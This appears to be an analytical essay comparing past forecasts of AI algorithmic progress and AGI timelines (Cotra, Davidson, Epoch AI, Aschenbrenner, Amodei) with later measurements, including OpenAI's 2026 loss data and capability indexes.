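The same measured improvement could therefore correspond to growth in effective compute by a factor of three or a factor of thousands. Dividing this factor by the growth in physical compute gives the part due to algorithms. If effective compute grew 74x and physical compute grew 20x, algorithms became 3.7 times as efficient. If physical compute also grew 74x, algorithms did not improve at all by this measure.

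OpenAI has not published the compute figures. If it had increased training compute by 4x a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for large language models, it would have used about 130 times as much after three and a half years. That exceeds the growth in effective compute in the first three rows, which would mean that OpenAI's methods had become worse since GPT-4. This is hard to believe, so either the irreducible loss is near the top of the table's range, the exponent is wrong for code, or OpenAI's pretraining runs grew much more slowly than the field's.

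Three sets of numbers would settle most of this: the training compute of each of the 13 models, the losses of several smaller models trained with a single year's methods and tested on the same code, and the value of E fitted to those smaller runs. Raschka asked for the simplest part, the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months and has called on them to publish data on it.

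Even a chart against compute would need a correction for the amount of text used in training. Patel and Han note that companies train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This raises the loss for a given amount of training compute, so a company could lower its loss without any new method by moving back toward the recommended balance.

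If methods stay fixed and compute grows by a constant factor each year, the formula gives a loss that falls more slowly over time, because each year removes the same fraction of a shrinking remainder. The sevenfold speedup in the 2026 line therefore means that something must have changed at OpenAI early that year, whether in compute, methods, data or the balance of its training runs. Cotra and Denain call the acceleration "very striking", discuss several ways to interpret it and ask for more data.

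### Delayed research and unused compute

The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI was also widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years. On this account, the company then fixed its training problems, applied the methods its researchers had developed in the meantime, and used computing capacity that had been growing all along.

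gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, or from an internal model with the same pretraining as Astra. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI could have completed a few increasingly large runs in that time, especially if they overlapped.

A backlog of unused ideas can make measured progress much faster than the underlying research. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found ways to cut compute by 3x every year for two years, but the company did not use them in a successful large run until 2026. Applying them all within six months would bring a 9x gain, a rate of 81x a year, even though research never advanced faster than 3x a year. Unused hardware would add to the effect. Once the backlog ran out, the loss should fall more slowly again, even if research continued at the same speed.

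OpenAI's own data offer some support for this. GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could thus reach that level a year earlier by making a model bigger, and the long plateau partly reflects a choice not to keep doing so. Patel and Han's description of model research also fits. They think it may have helped mainly by making larger training runs workable, through preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, rather than by saving compute at a given size. A company that solved such problems in 2026 would see its loss drop sharply, though a small-scale test of the same methods might show little gain in efficiency.

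gw does not claim that this account is certainly true, only that it is the default explanation, and faults METR for leaving it out of the analysis. I think that is a fair criticism, since the account needs no increase in the speed of research. But it rests on executives' remarks and industry gossip about compute. It also doesn't rule out a real speedup on top of the backlog. A METR staff member, speaking personally, said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's data as further evidence that progress is speeding up.

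Anthropic's data provide a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect them. Anthropic's chief science officer responded to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies use different test data, so the two slopes are not directly comparable.

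That result is evidence against both extreme explanations. If OpenAI's delays had caused the whole break, Anthropic's curve should have no break, and if methods across the industry had suddenly started to improve seven times as fast, Anthropic's break should be about as sharp as OpenAI's. The public evidence fits a moderate speedup in pretraining across companies, made larger at OpenAI by the end of a two-year stall. Growth in compute could still explain the part of the speedup that the companies share.

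### Capability indexes without a matching break

Two broad measures of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's index, MCI, have no break in early 2026. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind MCI. METR had expected a sudden improvement in loss to appear in test results too, because it thinks base-model loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

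Epoch AI's scores for the best models show no clear change in the trend around that time. The top score rose from 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, or about 12 points a year. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year since December. The interval around each score is about four points wide, so the two rates are indistinguishable. However, these scores end only a month after METR's break in the loss, so most of the evidence for "no break" has to come from the later models in the indexes.

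In a research note of December 5, 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length or check their work. Improving at the second can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. ECI and MCI scores reflect both abilities, because models can use as many output tokens as help them. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at using tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly at prediction in 2026, their scores could have risen steadily even though the pace of improvement in loss changed. METR reviews such notes less than its reports and says they don't necessarily represent its views.

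Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards successful answers. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ECI scores but left the loss almost unchanged.

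The capability indexes do have a break, but at a different time. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the break happened separately at each company. The slope of OpenAI's best ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this view, reasoning models caused both breaks, though many people attributed Anthropic's to AI coding assistants.

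OpenAI's capability scores thus accelerated while its loss was flat, then stayed on trend when its loss began to improve faster. The second half of METR's explanation is less secure, since it requires progress in using tokens to have slowed by about as much as progress in prediction sped up. That would be a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and compute from one to the other. Scoring the same models on tasks with a strict output limit would test the explanation. If it is correct, those scores should have barely moved before 2026 and risen sharply afterward.

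Another possibility is that the indexes are missing something. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, and an index has trouble registering a sudden improvement if the best models already pass most of its tests. The number of models is also small, so it is difficult to tell a change of slope from a single jump. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's capability data for Anthropic and found that a jump at the new Mythos family of models plus a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain them. OpenAI's 13 losses also don't settle whether there was a change of slope or a single jump.

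### Which forecasts the evidence can score

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet convert its loss data into an annual factor, so the forecasts of 2023 to 2025 have to be compared with the measurements in the previous section. The table again shows what share of the growth the forecasters expected, based on Patel and Han's small training runs, Anson Ho's best guess and Scher's median for catch-up progress.

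| Forecast or estimate | Annual factor | Against 1.9x (pretraining, small scale) | Against 10x (including post-training) | Against 16x (catch-up) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, first default, midpoint | 3.5x | 200% | 55% | 46% |
| Epoch AI, vision rate | 2.5x | 146% | 40% | 33% |
| Epoch AI, vision rate with multiplier | 1.8x | 97% | 27% | 22% |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2x | 182% | 50% | 42% |
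| Amodei | 4x | 219% | 60% | 50% |

Cotra's average of 1.35x was too slow by all three of these measures. The later figures are mostly too fast by the first and too slow by the others. For Aschenbrenner, the first comparison is more relevant because the forecast left out most of what post-training adds. But that comparison does not show that Aschenbrenner's rate of growth was wrong by a factor of two, because most of the period it covers came before the forecast and its training runs were well over a million times smaller than the largest of recent years. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would make 1.9x too high for the frontier. The MIT experiments suggest that savings from new designs grow with scale, which would make 1.9x too low.

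Epoch AI's adjusted rate of 1.8x is almost exact in the first column, but this match also deserves some suspicion. The staff applied the multiplier because they expected progress toward transformative models to be slower than in vision. If language models are the right stand-in for transformative ones, the multiplier made the forecast worse, because Ho and colleagues found that language models improved slightly faster than image classifiers. The match depends on preferring one small-scale experiment to a statistical fit with a very wide error range.

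Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 100x gain has another year to run. To test it, OpenAI or someone with similar resources would have to train models of several sizes with GPT-4's methods, then extrapolate from the results to estimate how much compute those methods would need to match the best base model of December 2027. If the estimate is about 100 times the compute the new model used, the forecast was right, and anything from 10 to 1,000 times falls within its range. The 2026 loss data make a result near the bottom of that range less likely than it seemed during OpenAI's plateau, but how much less depends on compute figures the company has not released.

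The two forecasts of catch-up progress from late 2025, Scher's and the commenter's, end in 2026. Scoring either requires compute estimates for the small, efficient models released that year, along with their scores on the same version of the benchmark index.

*AI 2027* forecast that algorithmic progress would be 50% faster with AI, but this may never be measured cleanly because no company does the same research without AI. Pachocki has since made a related prediction that breakthroughs in pretraining methods could arrive in large numbers as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing ideas, but he gave no rate. If OpenAI keeps publishing its loss and adds the training compute behind each model, anyone will be able to check whether the steep trend of 2026 continued after the backlog was used up.

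## Whether the errors ran in one direction and what they did to timeline models

Forecasters mostly underestimated algorithmic progress until 2023. Later forecasts have generally been close to or above the measured rate for pretraining. The table lists forecasts with a stated or assumed yearly rate that can be checked against later measurements. For most of them, the measured rate used for comparison ranges from 1.9x a year, in Patel and Han's small training runs, to 3x, Epoch AI's estimate for language models. The tournament's questions were about image classifiers, so its two rows use the vision study's halving time of nine months.

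| Date | Forecaster | Annual factor forecast | Annual factor measured | Share of growth expected | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Cotra, average over anchors | 1.35x | 1.9x to 3x | 27% to 47% | Too slow |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, median | 1.5x | 2.5x | 47% | Too slow |
| 2022 | Tournament experts, slow and fast ends | 1.4x to 1.7x | 2.5x | 38% to 58% | Too slow |
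| 2023 | Davidson | 1.3x | 1.9x to 3x | 24% to 41% | Too slow |
| May 2023 | Epoch AI, first default | 3.5x | 1.9x to 3x | 115% to 200% | Too fast |
| July 2023 | Epoch AI, vision rate with multiplier | 1.8x | 1.9x to 3x | 56% to 97% | Too slow |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | 3.2x | 1.9x to 3x | 105% to 182% | Too fast |
| January 2025 | Amodei | 4x | 1.9x to 3x | 126% to 219% | Too fast |

The overestimates are less certain than the underestimates. Aschenbrenner and Amodei were describing progress in the mid-2020s, while most of the evidence behind the 1.9x and 3x figures is older. Even Amodei's rate is too low if Ho's best guess of 10x a year, which includes post-training, is right.

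### How many of the forecasts are independent

Most of the eight rows share a source, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent forecasts would be. Cotra and Amodei both started from Hernandez and Brown's paper, and the tournament's organizers built their question around its 44x figure. Davidson extended Cotra's framework and reached nearly the same rate, so that forecast probably isn't independent either. Epoch AI took its vision rate from its own study, which used the same ImageNet test as the 2020 paper. Its researchers also produced the 3x estimate, so some of the agreement between Epoch AI's forecasts and the measurements comes from shared data and methods.

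The forecasters made their own adjustments to the published rates. Cotra lengthened the halving time from 16 months to an average of 28, and the superforecasters lengthened it to 19. Epoch AI's staff expected progress toward transformative models to be about two thirds as fast as in vision. Amodei instead raised the rate from 1.68x to 4x. If each adjustment had been equally likely to be toward faster or slower progress, at least three of the four would have been toward slower progress 31% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of a general bias toward caution. A better-supported conclusion is that one measurement of slow progress influenced several forecasts.

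### Crox's report card on Davidson's model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson replaced Cotra's steady exponential decline in the compute requirement with a semi-endogenous growth model. In such a model, the speed of progress depends on how quickly research inputs, such as workers and computing power, are growing. Davidson assumed that each doubling of inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency:

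annual factor = (yearly growth in research inputs)^1.25

By default, the model assumes that research inputs grow by 18% a year plus population growth, so efficiency improves by a little over 1.2x a year. Later critics round the rate to 1.3x. In the model, AI systems also speed up research as they improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work people do) from Cotra's 2053 to 2043.

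In 2025, John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since. Alexander's essay repeats the comparison with slightly lower measured figures.

| Input, growth per year | Davidson's default | Measured, in Alexander's essay | Measured, as Crox used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x | About 4x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | About 3x |
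| Effective compute | 2.5x | 10.7x | About 12x |

Crox kept Davidson's formula and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year to match the measured 3x, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The 2.4x doesn't come from data on research budgets, so the model's fit to the past doesn't show that Davidson was right about how research turns into efficiency.

The errors have a large effect on the dates. Davidson's central estimate is that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold between AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them. At the default growth rates, that takes about ten years if AI doesn't help with research. Correcting only the algorithmic rate shortens it to 5.3 years, and correcting only the growth of physical compute, to 4x a year, shortens it to 5.6, so the two errors matter about equally in this model. Correcting both shortens it to 3.7 years.

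Crox also lowered the compute needed for full automation from the original model's 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating everything. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had around 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, which implies the lower figure. This is the more debatable change, as Crox acknowledges, because the 2.5% is a judgment within a range of 1% to 10%. The four dates below come from Crox's runs of the model.

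| Change to the model | Full economic automation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios outside the interactive model. In the central one, compute and algorithmic progress slow gradually, and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. It arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario and in 2035 in the conservative one. Crox's updated forecast is the average of the three, about 2030.

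Astral Codex Ten describes this as a move from 2043 to 2030 caused by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. That description omits the lower compute requirement, which alone moved the date by eight years, compared with five or six for the growth rates. Correcting only algorithmic progress would have moved the date by less than five or six years, because the growth-rate row also corrects physical compute. Astral Codex Ten also starts from Davidson's median of 2043, whereas Crox starts from 2040, the date in the interactive version.

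### The 3.6x figure in Alexander's essay

Alexander's February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten applies Crox's comparison to Cotra and concludes that a single bad input ruined an otherwise excellent forecast. The essay gives 3.6x as the measured yearly growth in physical compute and 10.7x as the total once algorithms are included. It then says that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to get 3.6x better every year, a number that doesn't seem to fit.

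The 3.6x a year that Alexander attributes to Davidson is almost certainly too high. In the model's default settings, the share of world output spent on computing grows 1.19x a year, the share of that computing used for training grows 1.55x, and world output grows 1.03x, for a combined 1.9x. Multiplying by 1.3x for algorithms gives just under 2.5x, which matches Crox's figure for the original model. A total of 3.6x with algorithms at 1.3x would require physical compute to grow 2.8x a year. Alexander most likely took the 3.6x from the wrong part of the comparison.

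Cotra's expected growth is harder to reduce to a single yearly rate because she expected spending to rise rapidly at first. Her forecasts for chip prices and algorithms together give about 1.8x a year, so a total of 3.6x would require spending to double annually. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls that she predicted the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly.

The correction makes Davidson's miss larger. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast of 3.6x captures 54% of the actual 10.7x growth, while a forecast of 2.5x captures only 39%. The correction also shows that physical compute contributed much of the error, since Davidson's 1.9x is only half of the measured 3.6x on the same scale. Algorithms account for about 57% of the model's total shortfall, and physical compute for the other 43%. Alexander, by contrast, judges both forecasters to have been close on spending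 and chip prices, and attributes their misses to algorithmic progress.

Alexander's diagnosis fits Cotra better, since her forecast of physical compute held up. But the claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast "very close" needs a qualification, because her caps on the total gain would also have had to rise. With efficiency gains of 3x a year, the medium-horizon anchor would have reached its cap by the end of 2026. The 2030 date is not a test of the claim, because Crox reran Davidson's model rather than Cotra's.

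Alexander adds that Cotra's smaller errors all happened to push in the same direction. This matters a lot when inputs are multiplied. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, independent errors partly cancel and typically leave the result wrong by a factor of about five, but errors in the same direction make it wrong by a factor of 32.

### Objections to the essay

Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had misread his 2021 argument as predicting a new paradigm beyond deep learning. He said he had meant only that an advance within deep learning, even one as modest as a better mixture-of-experts design, would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it reduced the compute required faster than by half every two years. He considers reasoning models to be such an advance. He had discussed the idea with Christiano in the 2010s but left it out of the critique, partly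 to avoid drawing attention to it. Alexander edited the passage.

On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky was right, even without counting reasoning models. A halving every two years is a gain of 1.4x a year, and even the 1.9x estimate for pretraining efficiency is higher. But that reading is close to Alexander's own diagnosis that the model had the right structure and too slow a rate. The two still disagree about reasoning models. Another critic pointed out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used around a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something that Cotra's model did not include. A defender of Cotra answered that the compute used to answer questions soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

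A different objection concerns Cotra's starting point, her estimate of how inefficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with the brain. She settled on about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, give or take one, relying on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights this as a point Alexander had not heard before.

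At Cotra's average rate, algorithms improve by 2.6 orders of magnitude in 20 years, and at 3x a year they improve by 9.5 orders of magnitude. An estimate that comes out the same in 2000, 2020 and 2040 must therefore be badly wrong in at least two of those years, and there is no particular reason to think it is right in 2020. The error could go either way. Each order of magnitude of error shifts the forecast by about two and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5x a year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7x. Faster growth reduces the effect of a wrong starting point, which may be why few people noticed this one.

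Some readers thought it was too early to judge the models, since neither 2043 nor 2053 has arrived. Alexander agreed that this was a judgment call, but argued that both models depend on an estimate of algorithmic progress now known to be wrong, and that the correct estimate gives an earlier date. A commenter added that the models had also predicted a path to those dates, and that this path was already wrong. Another reader argued that Cotra could not have foreseen the investment boom after ChatGPT, and that shortening a forecast because investment rose does not discredit the original. This argument defends Davidson better than Cotra, because her spending forecast was one of her successes.

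### Why the early forecasts were too slow

The tournament is evidence against the simplest version of the most popular explanation, that forecasters relied on one narrow dataset. The tournament's question concerned only image classification, so a dataset of image classifiers was the right one to use. The superforecasters still predicted progress that was too slow, because the 2020 paper's method gave a lower rate than the later vision study found on the same test.

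Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the easy savings on AlexNet. A reader on Astral Codex Ten asked whether progress at the frontier should also slow once researchers have found the easy savings there. Alexander wasn't sure, but he thought returns might diminish for reducing the compute needed to reach any given level of AI, and not for advancing the frontier as a whole. There is little direct evidence that a target's difficulty affects efficiency gains, as the comparison of vision and language targets showed.

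Cotra's deliberate caution explains about as much of her error as her choice of data does. Alexander plays this down, arguing in the comments that her date would still have been far too late even if she had adjusted Hernandez and Brown's rate upward. The numbers don't clearly support this. She lengthened the 16-month halving time by a factor of 1.75. Shortening it by the same factor would have given about nine months, or 2.5x a year, which is 83% of the growth implied by Epoch AI's 3x. With the caps raised to match, her model would have had nearly the right rate of algorithmic progress.

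More research time might have raised Cotra's estimate, but extra effort did not reliably lead forecasters to predict faster progress. Cotra spent less time on this input than on any other main one. With more time, she could not have found a second study of training efficiency in deep learning, because none existed. She might have used more of the one she had, which also reported a six-month halving time for translation. Averaging the yearly rates for vision and translation gives 1.4 halvings a year, or 2.6x, which is 87% of the halvings per year implied by 3x. Davidson built a far more elaborate model three years later and still used a rate of about 1.3x. Epoch AI's researchers, who had studied the question more than anyone, also adjusted their measured rate downward.

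Expecting progress to return to an older, slower trend contributed less to error in the tournament than the participants' written arguments suggest. The superforecasters' median was still 83% of the growth on Hernandez and Brown's trend. Removing the expected slowdown entirely would have raised their score against the vision study only from 47% to 56%, so most of their error came from the trend itself.

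### Whether Cotra fitted the inputs to the conclusion

One of the first commenters on the Astral Codex Ten essay suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, on this view, she would have changed some other input until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter did not accuse her of deceiving anyone, only of the motivated reasoning that most people engage in.

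The commenter cites as evidence Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median in the same direction as opinion among people who follow AI, although she attributed most of the changes to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Alexander answered that she had little freedom to choose a rate because only one usable study existed. The commenter replied that the update lists about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none of them is simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could evidently have reached an earlier date in other ways. Kokotajlo's spreadsheet, which gave a median of about 2030, also supports this point.

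This hypothesis is hard to test, but a forecaster steering toward a respectable date should choose unremarkable values wherever a bold one would lead to a startling date. Cotra's spending forecast was bold. One commenter with views on finance recalls thinking it was naive about how much money investors would commit, and now concedes that she was right. Cotra could easily have avoided a startling date by forecasting slower growth in spending. Hadshar found that the tournament superforecasters' more conventional inputs moved the model's median to around 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow more slowly.

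Forecasting AGI by 2050 was also less respectable in 2020 than it looks now, and several readers remember that people took a lot of convincing that it could arrive by then. One says that the report shortened his own timeline considerably, and that he would have trusted it less if it had contained the correct rate of algorithmic progress. This is some evidence that the audience created pressure toward later dates, but not that Cotra gave in to it. She was open about how little work had gone into that input, which counts against the idea that she was presenting a fixed conclusion as a finding.

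### Forecasts of other AI quantities

If forecasters generally underestimate AI, their forecasts of other quantities should show it too. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of the year, and Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

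| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
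| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. A group that already expected rapid progress did not underestimate it much over a single year, at least on benchmarks. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

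The revenue forecast was much worse. Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to grow only two- or threefold, which would have led to at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, and it grew 4.8-fold. The same people greatly overestimated how much public concern about technology would rise, so they were not too cautious about everything related to AI.

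Over a slightly later period, the errors were more one-sided. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by expecting whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

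Some forecasts underestimated progress by a wide margin. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

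Todd gives two reasons why the earlier forecasts missed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores move, and now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Treating the first step as smaller is the same mistake as measuring exponential growth on a linear scale, and it also makes early progress look smaller than it is. Todd's forecasts improved after both corrections.

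Even forecasters who know about the earlier errors have repeated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, by then at METR, revisits predictions made on January 14, 2026 for the end of that year. With ten months left, the predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

An older analysis from Open Philanthropy offers some indirect evidence about forecasts of algorithmic progress. It found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. General pessimism about AI can't explain errors in both directions. Like the Metaculus forecasts for ImageNet and training compute, these errors are consistent with underestimating how much developers could get out of each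 unit of compute.
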